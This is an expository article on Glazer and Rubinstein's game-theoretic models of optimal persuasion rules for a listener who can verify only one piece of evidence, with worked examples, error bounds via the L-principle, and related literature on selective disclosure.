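# Optimal persuasion rules for a listener who can verify only one piece of evidence

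## The problem of deciding on one checked fact

In game theory, a persuasion problem arises when one party knows the facts, another has to decide, and the informed party wants the same decision whatever the facts are. The deciding party therefore has good reason to distrust what it hears. If it could verify everything, it could still make the right decision. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied what it should do when the right decision depends on several facts and it can verify only one.

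Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) begins with a job application. A worker tells an employer about two similar jobs he has held. The employer wants to hire him only if his average performance in them was above a certain level, but she has time to interview at most one of his former employers thoroughly. In the paper's other examples, the listener can also check only part of the evidence. A judge would release a suspect if two witnesses' statements substantially contradict each other, but can investigate only one witness, whose testimony alone cannot show a contradiction. An investigator wants to know whether a doctor's combination of two procedures harmed a patient, but can verify the details of only one procedure. A consultant recommends a project to a client and will profit from it either way, and the client can verify only some of the consultant's claims.

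The deciding party cannot punish a lie in any of these cases. A worker caught exaggerating doesn't get the job, but he wouldn't have got it by telling the truth either. So the employer should expect every applicant to claim a good record, and she controls only how she responds. The problem therefore differs from the costly audits that Robert Townsend analysed in 1979, where the issue is whether to pay for a check and payments depend on the result.

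### States, aspects and errors

The *speaker* is the informed party, here the worker. The *listener* must either accept or reject the speaker's request. A *state* is the full list of facts that the speaker knows, and each entry on the list is an *aspect*. The worker's state has two aspects, his record in the first job and his record in the second. (The 2004 paper calls the state the speaker's "type".) The set A contains the states in which a listener who knew everything would accept, and a request made in one of them is *justified*. The set R contains the remaining states. The speaker wants the listener to accept as much when the state is in R as when it is in A.

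The listener does not know the state, but she knows how likely each one is. This is the prior probability, written p(x) for a state x. Before the speaker opens his mouth she settles on a *persuasion rule*, a plan for how she will respond to each claim or piece of evidence. The speaker knows the rule and chooses whatever gives him the best chance of acceptance. Call that chance α(x) when the state is x. The listener's chance of a mistake in that state, μ(x), is then

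μ(x) = 1 − α(x) if x is in A, and μ(x) = α(x) if x is in R.

Weighting each state by its likelihood gives the *error probability* of the rule:

error probability = Σ p(x) · μ(x), summed over all states x.

An optimal rule minimizes this sum, which does not include the speaker's welfare. Wrongly hiring someone and wrongly turning someone away count as equally bad, although Glazer and Rubinstein note that their results still hold if each state has its own weight for errors.

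Suppose, for example, that the worker's record in each of two jobs is either good or bad, the four combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him only if both records are good. If she hires anyone who can produce one good reference, she errs whenever exactly one record is good, so the error probability is 1/2. If she always calls the first employer and hires on a good report, she errs only when the first record is good and the second is bad, so the probability falls to 1/4. But she also gets 1/4 by rejecting everyone without calling, and a bound in the 2004 paper implies that no rule does better, so being able to make one call doesn't help her. If she instead wanted anyone with at least one good record, she could hire anyone who produces one good reference and never err.

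Most problems fall somewhere in between. Let each record be a number between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and let the request be justified when the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer decides without checking either record, she errs half the time. If she always checks the first record and hires when it is at least 1/2, she errs a quarter of the time. If she lets the worker choose which record she checks and hires when it is at least 2/3, she errs a sixth of the time.

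### Why talk alone fails

Without the phone, the employer can respond only to what the worker says. Her rule then gives each possible statement some chance of acceptance. Since any worker can freely make any statement, workers in every state choose one with the highest chance. α(x) is therefore the same in every state, and the employer accepts justified and unjustified requests equally often. She can do no better than to ignore what the worker says and rely on the prior, accepting everyone if A is more likely than R and no one if A is less likely.

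Economists call costless, unverifiable talk of this kind "cheap talk". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give a version with a company, Rayco, and an applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco wants able people in a demanding job and less able people in an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, a claim of high ability carries no information, because she would make it either way. With even odds on her ability and the payoffs in the example, Rayco then gives her the undemanding job whatever she says.

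The trouble comes from both the conflict of interest and the listener having only two possible answers. In his lecture notes, Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) lists a speaker who always wants the same one of two actions among the cases where no equilibrium conveys any information, then shows how a third option can change this. In his example, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good sells, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer also gains. When the listener can only accept or reject one request, the speaker has no such indifference.

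### Why full disclosure fails

A well-known result seems to solve the listener's problem when evidence is available. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer, because she assumes the worst about anything he conceals. A salesman whose hidden facts are better than that gains by showing them, so in the end only the salesman with the worst facts has nothing to gain by disclosing them.

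For this to work, the buyer has to notice that something is missing. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." But suppose an employer has time for only one reference. A worker with records of 0.7 and 0.65 and a worker with records of 0.7 and 0.1 can both present the 0.7 and say nothing about the other job, because she has no time to hear about it. She learns very little from their silence. Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that every unseen fact is no better than the weakest one shown. By that reasoning, the employer can conclude only that the second record is at most 0.7. The sum could then be anything from 0.7 to 1.4, so she still can't tell whether it reaches 1, which is what she wanted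 to know.

A worker with two good records can show only one reference. Showing the second would prove that he is not someone whose only good record is the first, and showing the first would prove that he is not someone whose only good record is the second, but he cannot prove both with one reference. Glazer and Rubinstein observe that their setting therefore violates a condition that Jesse Bull and Joel Watson call normality, under which anyone who can distinguish himself from each of two others separately can also distinguish himself from both at once.

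### Two models

Glazer and Rubinstein built two models of the situation, and they differ over who picks the fact.

In the *listener-checks model*, from 2004, the speaker learns the state and then makes any claim he likes, true or false. The listener hears the claim and chooses at most one aspect to check. She learns the true value of the aspect she checks, if any, and then accepts or rejects. She may choose the aspect at random, which is called *random checking*.

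*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) introduced the *speaker-shows model*, in which the speaker chooses the evidence and the listener only reacts. Each state has a set of statements that the speaker can make, so making a statement proves that the true state is one in which it is available. The speaker makes exactly one statement, and the listener accepts with the probability that her rule assigns to it. If that probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the rule uses *random acceptance*.

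The speaker-shows model covers more kinds of evidence. A single "statement" may combine several facts, for example two out of five, and a speaker who can prove something when it is true may not be able to prove its absence when it is false. A worker can produce a glowing letter much more easily than he can show that no such letter exists.

| | Speaker-shows model | Listener-checks model |
|---|---|---|
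| What the speaker does | Presents one piece of evidence that the true state makes available | Makes any claim, true or false |
| Who picks the fact | The speaker | The listener, after hearing the claim |
| What the listener sees | The evidence | The claim, and the true value of at most one aspect |
| Where a lottery could enter | In the decision to accept | In the choice of the aspect to check |
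| Does chance help the listener? | No | In some problems |

The last row matters most. When the number of states is finite, the speaker-shows model always has an optimal rule that is *deterministic*, meaning that it involves no randomness. In the listener-checks model, the optimal rule sometimes requires the listener to choose at random what to check, because a speaker who does not know which half of his story the listener will check takes a greater risk by inventing either half. Random acceptance does not help the listener in either model.

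Without random checking in the listener-checks model, the speaker can foresee which claim will lead to which check. By choosing his claim he chooses the fact, just as if he had shown it himself. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that the older model, restricted in this way, becomes a special case of the newer one. The two models therefore give different answers about chance only because the older one allows random checks. This connection is easy to miss in later summaries, such as the one in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), which describes the models one after the other and reports only a finding they share, about commitment.

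### Commitment and equilibrium

*Commitment* means that the listener can bind herself to a rule before the speaker speaks, like an employer who publishes her hiring rule and has to honour it. All the error probabilities above are for a listener who commits in this way.

Without commitment, the employer is a player in a game. The worker speaks, the employer considers what his words and the evidence suggest about him, and she does whatever looks best. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. The employer's beliefs must also fit the worker's plan. If she sees a reference of 0.7, she has to consider which workers would have chosen to show it. Glazer and Rubinstein use a strict version, sequential equilibrium, which requires her response to be the best one after every message she might receive. They call a persuasion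 rule *credible* if it is the listener's plan in some sequential equilibrium.

A rule could easily be optimal in advance and fail this test. It might tell the employer to accept a reference that, on reflection, comes mostly from workers she does not want. The ability to commit is often valuable for this reason. Yet in both models, if there are finitely many states, the listener can do as well without commitment as with it. Glazer and Rubinstein called the 2004 version of this result surprising, but they did not think a rule's plausibility depended on it, because a listener may keep to her rule for reasons outside the model, such as her reputation.

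*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes the 2004 paper as the first in a series on when a listener gains nothing by committing herself. Much recent work on persuasion concerns the speaker instead. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), for example, examines when a speaker who cannot commit to a disclosure policy does as well as one who can.

### Where the question came from

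Economists who design rules for extracting information usually rely on the revelation principle, which lets them consider only schemes in which people report the truth. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied settings in which the truth about a person determines which reports that person can make, and characterised the cases in which the principle still holds. Glazer and Rubinstein do not use the principle. They also explain that Green and Laffont's framework does not fit their problem because it does not allow lotteries, and because a report about both aspects would not reveal which of the two the speaker had proved.

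The other source is the philosophy of language. Paul Grice held that people read more into an utterance than its literal content because they assume that speaker and listener are cooperating. Glazer and Rubinstein ask what happens when the two want different things. Suppose someone who knows how all ten voters in an electorate will vote tells you that three of them, *a*, *d* and *g*, support candidate A. If the speaker is a friend, you would take the three as a fair sample and conclude that A will probably win. If the speaker wants you to believe that A will win, the same statement is a weak argument, because any such speaker who knew of three supporters would have named them.

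Grice's cooperative principle cannot explain how people interpret the second speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein instead imagine a "fictitious designer" who, before anyone speaks, chooses the rules of interpretation that make the listener err as rarely as possible. They had already taken this approach to arguments between two opponents in *Debates and Decisions* (2001). *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, their expository note on that work, describes the interpretation of an argument as embedded in the listener's mind rather than chosen by the listener. On that reading, a persuasion rule is more like a convention of language than a published hiring policy, and the designer's optimal rule is a standard to compare with people's actual conventions.

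## Rules that name the persuasive facts

Glazer and Rubinstein showed in their 2004 paper that every deterministic rule, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, amounts to a list of facts. The speaker wins if he can show that at least one fact on the list is true, and loses otherwise. This holds even for rules that look complicated. For example, an employer might call the first former boss after some claims and the second after others, and demand a different score each time.

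In the speaker-shows model, this follows from the definitions. A deterministic rule accepts each statement either always or never. The statements it accepts form the list, and the speaker wins in any state where he can make one of them.

In the listener-checks model, the listener responds to a claim. After hearing claim m, she checks aspect k(m) and accepts if its true value lies in the set V(m). Because the speaker can foresee the check, a worker who scored 0.8 in the first job can make any claim that leads the employer to check that job and accept a 0.8, even if what he says about the second job is false. He therefore wins if at least one claim leads to a check he passes. Let V₁ and V₂ be the sets of values of the first and second aspects that pass a check after at least one claim. A speaker in state (x₁, x₂) wins exactly when x₁ is in V₁ or x₂ is in V₂. Glazer and Rubinstein call V₁ and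 V₂ the *sets of persuasive facts*. The listener rejects everyone if both sets are empty and accepts everyone if they contain every possible value.

A list can go wrong in two ways, and its error probability is the sum of the two:

error probability = p(justified, but no listed fact) + p(unjustified, but at least one listed fact).

This gives a test of whether a fact, such as a particular value of the first aspect, belongs on the list. Some speakers with that value also have a listed fact in the second aspect and will win anyway, so listing the value affects only the others. The listener should list it if most of those others have justified requests, and leave it off if most have unjustified ones.

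The best list always passes this test, but so do some worse ones. Suppose a judge wants to release a suspect if two witnesses' testimonies differ, and each testimony takes one of the values 1 to 4, with all 16 combinations equally likely. Let the values 3 and 4 be persuasive for either witness. The judge then errs in four states, releasing the suspect at (3, 3) and (4, 4) and holding him at (1, 2) and (2, 1). Adding the value 2 for the first witness alone corrects the error at (2, 1) but creates one at (2, 2), so the list passes the test. Yet adding 2 for both witnesses reduces the number of errors to three.

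### Two scores

In the earlier example, a worker has two scores, each between 0 and 1, and a state is justified if they add up to at least 1. Because all combinations are equally likely, we can draw the states as a square with sides of length 1 and measure the error probability as an area. The diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right separates the justified states above it from the unjustified ones below.

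An employer who checks only the first score and hires if it is at least 1/2 wrongly hires someone with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 and wrongly rejects someone with 0.4 and 0.9. The pairs of scores that lead to each kind of mistake form a right triangle with legs of length 1/2 and area 1/8, so her total probability of error is 1/4.

If she lets the worker pick the score and keeps the same standard, the error probability is still 1/4. She no longer rejects anyone she should hire, because two scores that add up to at least 1 can't both be below 1/2. But she now wrongly hires both the worker with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 and the one with 0.1 and 0.6. These wrong acceptances form two triangles with an area of 1/8 each.

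What helps is to raise the standard. Let her hire anyone who can show a score of at least z, where z is between 1/2 and 1. She wrongly rejects workers whose scores are both below z although they add up to at least 1. These states form a triangle with two sides of length 2z − 1. She wrongly hires workers who have one score of at least z and another too low to bring the sum to 1, and they form two triangles, each with two sides of length 1 − z. Adding the three areas gives

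error(z) = (2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)².

At z = 1/2 the error is 1/4, as before. Its slope in z is 6z − 4, so it falls until z = 2/3 and rises afterwards. It has risen to 3/16 at z = 3/4 and to 1/2 at z = 1, where practically no one can get the job.

At z = 2/3, each of the three triangles has two sides of length 1/3 and an area of 1/18, so their total area is 1/6. One lies in the middle of the square, with corners at (2/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/3). It contains workers with two decent scores, such as 0.6 and 0.6, whom the employer rejects although they deserve the job. The other two lie against the edges and contain workers with one strong score and one very weak one, such as 0.7 and 0.1, whom she hires although they don't deserve it. The employer knows in advance that she will make both kinds of mistake. If she lowered the standard, she would add more undeserving workers than deserving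 ones.

The test for a single fact also gives a threshold of 2/3. Among workers who scored exactly 2/3 in the first job and have no listed score in the second, the second score is equally likely to be anywhere below 2/3. Their request is justified if that score is at least 1/3, so exactly half of them deserve the job, and the employer has no reason to move the threshold either way. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no other rule, with or without lotteries, has an error probability below 1/6.

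### Five facts

The main example in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper has five facts, each of which favours the speaker with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The request is justified when at least three facts are favourable, which is the case in half of the 32 equally likely states. The speaker can show only favourable facts, and only up to a fixed number of them.

If he can show three, the listener accepts any three favourable facts and never errs.

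If the speaker can show only one fact, a listener who accepts any favourable fact errs in 15 of the 32 states, because she accepts in every state except the one where he has none. She does better to name a single fact, say fact 1, and ignore the rest. She then wrongly rejects when fact 1 is unfavourable but at least three of the other four are favourable, which happens in five states. She wrongly accepts when fact 1 is favourable but at most one of the others is, which also happens in five, so her error probability is 10/32. Letting the speaker show either fact 1 or fact 2 cuts the wrong rejections from five to one but raises the wrong acceptances from five to nine, so the total stays at ten. Allowing a third fact raises the total to twelve. No deterministic rule does better than 10/32, although a listener who can choose at random which fact to check does somewhat better.

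When the listener can check two facts, the obvious rule is to accept any two favourable ones. This rule never rejects a justified request, but it wrongly accepts in all ten states with exactly two favourable facts, so the error probability is 10/32, the same as when the listener can check only one.

Suppose the listener accepts only if the speaker shows her two neighbouring favourable facts, which can be 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5. She wrongly accepts in four states, where the only favourable facts are one of these pairs. She also makes one new mistake, because a speaker whose favourable facts are 1, 3 and 5 has a justified request but no neighbouring pair to show. The error probability falls by half, to 5/32. Under the best rule, she divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts two favourable facts only if they come from the same group. Of any three facts,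 at least two must be in the same group, so every speaker with a justified request can persuade her. Only four pairs lie within a group, so she wrongly accepts in four states, and the error probability is 4/32.

| Facts shown | What the listener accepts | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Any favourable fact | 15 | 0 | 15/32 |
| One | Fact 1 only | 5 | 5 | 10/32 |
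| One | Fact 1 or fact 2 | 9 | 1 | 10/32 |
| Two | Any pair | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| Two | Neighbouring pairs | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| Two | Pairs within {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |
| Three | Any three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grouping helps, even though facts 1 and 2 are no better as evidence than facts 1 and 4, because speakers differ in how many pairs they can choose from. A speaker with three favourable facts can make three pairs, at least one of which lies within a group, so the restriction never stops a speaker with a justified request. A speaker with two favourable facts can make only one pair, and the restriction rules out six of the ten possible pairs because they contain one fact from each group.

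The listener can also build the list pair by pair. Each pair she lists makes her wrongly accept in one state, where the speaker has those two facts and no others. She also wrongly rejects a speaker who has exactly three facts if they contain no listed pair. If she lists only the pairs within {1, 2, 3}, she wrongly accepts in three states and wrongly rejects in three more, where the speaker has facts 4 and 5 and one other. Adding the pair {4, 5} creates one error and removes those three, so the total falls from six to four. The total depends on the sizes of the groups, not on which facts are in each. Groups of four and one would also let every justified speaker win, but a group of four contains six pairs, so she would err in six states.

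### How much choice to leave the speaker

In the one-fact case, the listener gains by refusing to accept most of the speaker's evidence. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, had already studied whether a party with private information who can verifiably disclose only part of it should be free to choose which part. They showed that limiting the choice can make disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that the model can be read in their terms as a search for the best deterministic rule when there are any number of yes-or-no facts and the request is justified if enough of them are favourable. The five-facts example with one fact shown is a problem of this type, and limiting the choice there lowers the error probability from 15/32 to 10/32.

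With two scores, however, the listener does better by letting the speaker choose which one to show. Scores come in degrees, so she can require a higher score when the speaker chooses. She can't do this with yes-or-no facts, because a favourable fact looks the same whether the speaker picked it from five or had only one.

But degrees help only if they bear on the decision. In another example from the 2006 paper, there are three independent numbers, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker wants to convince the listener that their median is above 0.5, but he can reveal only one of them. The median is above 0.5 when at least two of the numbers are, so it makes no difference how far above 0.5 any of them lies. Glazer and Rubinstein ask whether a value of 0.9 should persuade the listener more than a value of 0.6, and under the optimal rule they give, it doesn't. The listener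 accepts if the speaker shows that the first number is above 0.5, whether it is 0.6 or 0.9, and ignores the other two. She errs when the first number is on one side of 0.5 and both of the others are on the other side, which happens a quarter of the time.

A value of 0.9 would be stronger evidence than 0.6 under a different rule, where the speaker may reveal any of the three numbers and the listener accepts if it is high enough. The best threshold for such a rule is about 0.71, so 0.9 persuades her and 0.6 doesn't. But she then errs about 29 per cent of the time, more often than if she had named one number and treated every value above 0.5 alike.

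Later work has asked more generally when a listener learns more from evidence that someone has selected than from the same amount of evidence drawn at random. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, studied a seller whose product has two attributes. The buyer's value for the product is the sum of her values for each, but the seller can let her learn only one. A seller who knows nothing about her tastes in effect shows her an attribute at random, while one who has collected data on her shows her the attribute she will like better. If she is wary, she marks down the one she hasn't seen. For a broad class of common distributions, her estimates of the product's total value then vary more from case to case than they would after a random showing, which means that she learns more. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that privacy rules can backfire, because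 a seller who may not collect the data can't pick the attribute she will like better. But a buyer who doesn't realise that the seller is choosing will think too well of the product, and a seller who can set a personal price may capture the gain.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared the highest values picked from a larger sample with the same number of values drawn at random. They found conditions under which selection always helps the decision maker and others under which it always harms her. Which applies depends on the data's reverse hazard rate, the density at a given value divided by the probability of a value no higher than that. Whether a listener should restrict the speaker's choice therefore depends on how the facts are distributed and how they bear on the decision.

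### What a shown fact means

In all these examples, the listener's response to a fact depends on more than the fact itself. Suppose an employer learns by chance that a worker scored 0.6 in one of his jobs. She knows nothing about his other score, which is at least 0.4 with probability 0.6, so he probably deserves the job. Now suppose the worker chose to show her the 0.6 because it was the higher of his two scores. The other score is then between 0 and 0.6, and the chance that it is at least 0.4 is only one in three, so he probably doesn't deserve the job.

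If the employer comes across a score of t by chance, the request is justified with probability t. If the worker picked that score as his better one, the probability is 2 − 1/t, provided that t is at least 1/2. The adjustment is large for middling scores and very small for high ones. A score of 0.9, for example, still gives a probability of about 0.89. The employer sets the threshold at 2/3 because the probability there is exactly one half. An employer who treated the worker's chosen score as if it had been found by chance would set the threshold at 1/2.

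The contrast is sharper with five facts. If the listener happened to learn that facts 1 and 4 were favourable, the request would be justified if at least one of the other three were also favourable, which has a probability of 7/8. But if she follows the rule with the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and every speaker who can show two favourable facts from the same group does so, then only someone with exactly two favourable facts, one from each group, would offer her facts 1 and 4. The statement therefore proves that the request is unjustified, even though its literal content is strong evidence for the request.

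Glazer and Rubinstein connect this to pragmatics, the study of what an utterance conveys beyond its literal content. For the arrangement to work as a convention, speaker and listener need to have the same grouping in mind without discussing it. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the rule seems attractive when one grouping stands out. If the five facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, people will easily think of dividing them by gender, and naming two women or two men is then more persuasive than naming one of each. Glazer and Rubinstein offer this as a rationale for such inferences but don't claim that actual conventions arose this way.

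There is some evidence that people do allow for selection. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an informed party discloses verifiable evidence picked from a larger pool. The experiment was designed to measure the effect of picking evidence relative to the effect of hiding it, and the theory's main qualitative predictions held.

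Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the inference more directly with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five, and each may reveal one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter". Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick. Taken literally, it is mild evidence in his favour. But if it is his longest, and the other four are spread evenly between 1 and 6 inches, the expected average of all five is only about 4 inches.

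In their model, the listener works backwards from how the speaker would have chosen. The speaker reveals a stick u with a probability proportional to

L₀(goal | u)^β,

where L₀(goal | u) is the belief in his favoured conclusion that u would produce in someone who took it at face value, and β measures how strongly he wants to persuade. At β = 0 he picks a stick at random, and the listener can safely take it literally. As β grows he becomes ever more likely to reveal his strongest stick, and a weak one then suggests that he has nothing better.

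The experiment had 723 participants after exclusions. Barnett and colleagues first asked each participant which stick a contestant would choose to reveal from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. The participants then played the judge and rated their belief on a scale where 50 was neutral. About two thirds had expected the contestant to reveal his strongest stick. When these participants saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in his conclusion fell to 34.7, so his evidence backfired. The other third had expected him to reveal something weaker, and the same evidence left their average at 50.1. A model in which the first group allowed for the contestant's selection of evidence and the second took the evidence literally fitted the answers better than models in which people simply compare evidence with a fixed standard.

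The experiment did not assign these expectations, so, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how much attention they paid. Everyone also answered the question about the contestant's choice before acting as judge, which may have prompted some people to think about selection when they would otherwise have taken the stick at face value.

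## The lower bound on error and the search for the best rule

An employer who has found a good rule still doesn't know whether a better one exists. If each of two scores can take five values, she could list any of ten facts as persuasive, which makes 1,024 possible lists. There are also infinitely many rules that use chance. Glazer and Rubinstein avoid comparing all these rules by finding small groups of states in which every rule must make at least a certain amount of error, then adding up those minimum errors.

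### Three states that no rule gets right

The employer in the earlier example wants only workers with good records in both jobs. If she would hire such a worker after checking his first job, she would also hire someone who told her the same story but was good only in the first job. The same holds for the second job. So she can't accept the deserving worker and reject both imitators.

Glazer and Rubinstein call three such states an L. With two aspects, an L consists of a justified state (i, j), an unjustified state (i, s) with the same first aspect, and an unjustified state (t, j) with the same second aspect. On a grid, the justified state lies at the corner of the letter and the unjustified states lie at the ends of its arms. The *L-principle* says that under any rule, with or without chance,

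μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

To prove the lower bound, suppose the speaker in state (i, j) makes the claim most likely to persuade the listener. She rejects him with probability r, accepts him after checking the first aspect with probability a₁, after checking the second with probability a₂, and without checking anything with probability a₀. These four probabilities add up to 1, and her error in state (i, j) is r.

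A speaker in state (i, s) can make the same claim, and a check of his first aspect gives the same result, so the listener accepts him with probability at least a₀ + a₁. Similarly, the listener accepts a speaker in state (t, j) with probability at least a₀ + a₂. Either speaker may have a better claim, but that would only add to the listener's errors. The three errors therefore sum to at least r + a₁ + a₂ + 2a₀ = 1 + a₀, which is at least 1.

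This explains why one phone call did not help the employer who wanted two good records. Three of her four equally likely states form an L, so every rule has an error probability of at least 1/4, and she can already achieve that by rejecting everyone.

In the speaker-shows model, a justified speaker may have many statements to choose from, and it may take several unjustified speakers to make all the same statements. In 2006, Glazer and Rubinstein therefore defined an L more generally as a justified state x together with a set T of unjustified states, such that every statement available in x is also available in at least one state in T. The L is *minimal* if removing any state from T would break this condition.

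For example, suppose a speaker can show up to two of five facts, and his favourable facts are 1, 2 and 3. He can show 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Each of these pairs has an unjustified state in which only those two facts are favourable. His state and these three form a minimal L.

To prove the general principle, let s be the justified speaker's best statement, which the listener accepts with probability α(x). The listener's error in state x is 1 − α(x). At least one speaker in T can also make s, so she wrongly accepts that speaker with probability at least α(x). These two errors alone add up to at least 1.

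### Certifying a rule by counting

If two Ls have no state in common, their errors add up. So when all states are equally likely and there are H disjoint Ls, every rule makes at least H errors, counting an error made with probability 1/2 as half an error. A rule that makes exactly H errors is therefore optimal.

Suppose a worker's score in each of two jobs is a whole number from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the employer should hire the worker only if the scores add up to at least 7. If she hires anyone who can show a 5, she makes five errors: she wrongly rejects workers at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), and wrongly hires workers at (1, 5) and (5, 1). If she also accepted a 4, she would make six errors, all of them wrong hires. She would also make six if she checked only the first job and required at least a 4.

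Five disjoint Ls prove that she can stop looking:

| Justified state | Unjustified, same first score | Unjustified, same second score | Where the rule errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | (5, 1) |

No state appears in two of the Ls, so every rule makes at least five errors. Her rule makes exactly one error in each L and none in the ten states not in the table, so the lowest possible error probability is 5/25.

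The same method can prove that a check is worthless. Suppose two aspects each take the value 1, 2 or 3, and the request is justified only if the two values are equal. The nine states divide into three Ls: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1); (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2); and (3, 3), (3, 1), (1, 3). Every rule therefore makes at least three errors. A listener who rejects everyone without checking makes exactly three, so checking cannot reduce her errors.

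When scores can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many Ls, so we add up areas instead. The employer's threshold of 2/3 leaves three triangles of error, each with an area of 1/18. In the triangle of workers she wrongly rejects, both scores are below 2/3. Each state (x₁, x₂) in this triangle forms an L with the states (x₁ − 1/3, x₂) and (x₁, x₂ − 1/3), which are both unjustified because the original scores add up to less than 4/3. As (x₁, x₂) moves through its triangle, the other two states trace out two more triangles of the same size. The errors in each L add up to at least 1, so any rule's total error over the first triangle and these two is at least 1/18.

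The workers she wrongly hires for a strong first score, such as (0.7, 0.1), belong to a different L. Each such worker (x₁, x₂) forms an L with the justified state (x₁, x₂ + 1/3) and the unjustified state (x₁ − 2/3, x₂ + 1/3), which for (0.7, 0.1) are about (0.7, 0.43) and (0.03, 0.43). These Ls again make up three triangles of equal size, on which any rule has a total error of at least 1/18. Swapping the two scores gives the same bound for workers wrongly hired for a strong second score. The nine triangles do not overlap, so every rule has an error probability of at least 3/18, or 1/6, which the employer's rule achieves.

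### When the Ls overlap

Disjoint Ls do not always give a strong enough bound. In the five-facts problem with two facts shown, the best known rule makes four errors in 32 states, but no more than two Ls can be mutually disjoint. Two Ls are disjoint only if they come from groups of three facts with no pair in common, such as {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5}. Any other group of three shares a pair with one of these.

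Glazer and Rubinstein use all the overlapping Ls together. There are ten states with exactly three favourable facts, and each gives an L with three of the ten states that have exactly two. Each two-fact state appears in three of these Ls, because any of the three remaining facts could be added to its pair. Let a be the total error over the three-fact states and b the total error over the two-fact states. Adding up the ten inequalities gives

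a + 3b ≥ 10.

If errors could be fractions, the smallest total would be 10/3, with an error of 1/3 in every two-fact state and none elsewhere. This satisfies every L constraint. But in the speaker-shows model some optimal rule is deterministic, and its error in each state is 0 or 1, so a and b are whole numbers. If b is 3, a must be at least 1, and if b is 4, a can be 0. Smaller values of b require a larger total, so no rule makes fewer than four errors. The rule with the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} makes exactly four, so it is optimal.

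Counting errors in whole numbers matters in the same way when the speaker wants to prove that the median of three numbers is above 0.5 and can reveal only one of them. If each number's distance from 0.5 is held fixed, there are eight combinations of above and below. Three justified combinations have exactly two numbers above 0.5, and three unjustified ones have exactly one. A speaker whose first and second numbers are above 0.5 can be imitated by two unjustified speakers, one with only the first number above and one with only the second. These three combinations form an L, which must contain at least one error. There are three such Ls, and each unjustified combination appears in two of them, so a + 2b ≥ 3, where a and b are the numbers of errors on the justified and unjustified combinations. The total could be as low as 1.5 if fractional errors were allowed, but in whole numbers it is at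 least 2. The lowest possible error probability is therefore 2/8, which the listener achieves by naming one number in advance and being persuaded only if it is above 0.5.

### From a set of errors to a rule

These examples suggest a general procedure, which Glazer and Rubinstein proved correct for every speaker-shows problem with finitely many states. Instead of searching through rules, the listener searches through possible patterns of error. She gives each state x a value μ(x) and solves

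minimize Σ p(x) · μ(x),

where every μ(x) is 0 or 1 and the values in every minimal L add up to at least 1. Problems of this kind, with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables, are known as integer programmes.

She then builds a rule from the solution. She accepts a statement s if it meets two conditions:

- At least one justified speaker in a state with μ = 0 can make it.
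- Every unjustified speaker who can make it is in a state with μ = 1.

She rejects all other statements. In the five-facts problem, one solution puts errors in the four states where the only favourable facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. The only unjustified speaker who can show facts 1 and 2 is in one of those states, so she accepts that pair. She rejects facts 1 and 4 because an unjustified speaker with only those two facts is in a state with μ = 0. She also rejects any single fact, because a speaker with no other favourable fact could show it. This gives the rule with two groups.

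The procedure works because the listener's rule errs only in states where the solution already has an error. If she accepted none of the statements available in a justified state with μ = 0, each of them would also be available in some unjustified state with μ = 0. Those unjustified states and the justified one would form an L whose errors add up to 0, which the constraints rule out. So she accepts at least one of the speaker's statements in every justified state with μ = 0. In an unjustified state with μ = 0, the speaker can't make any statement she accepts, by the second condition.

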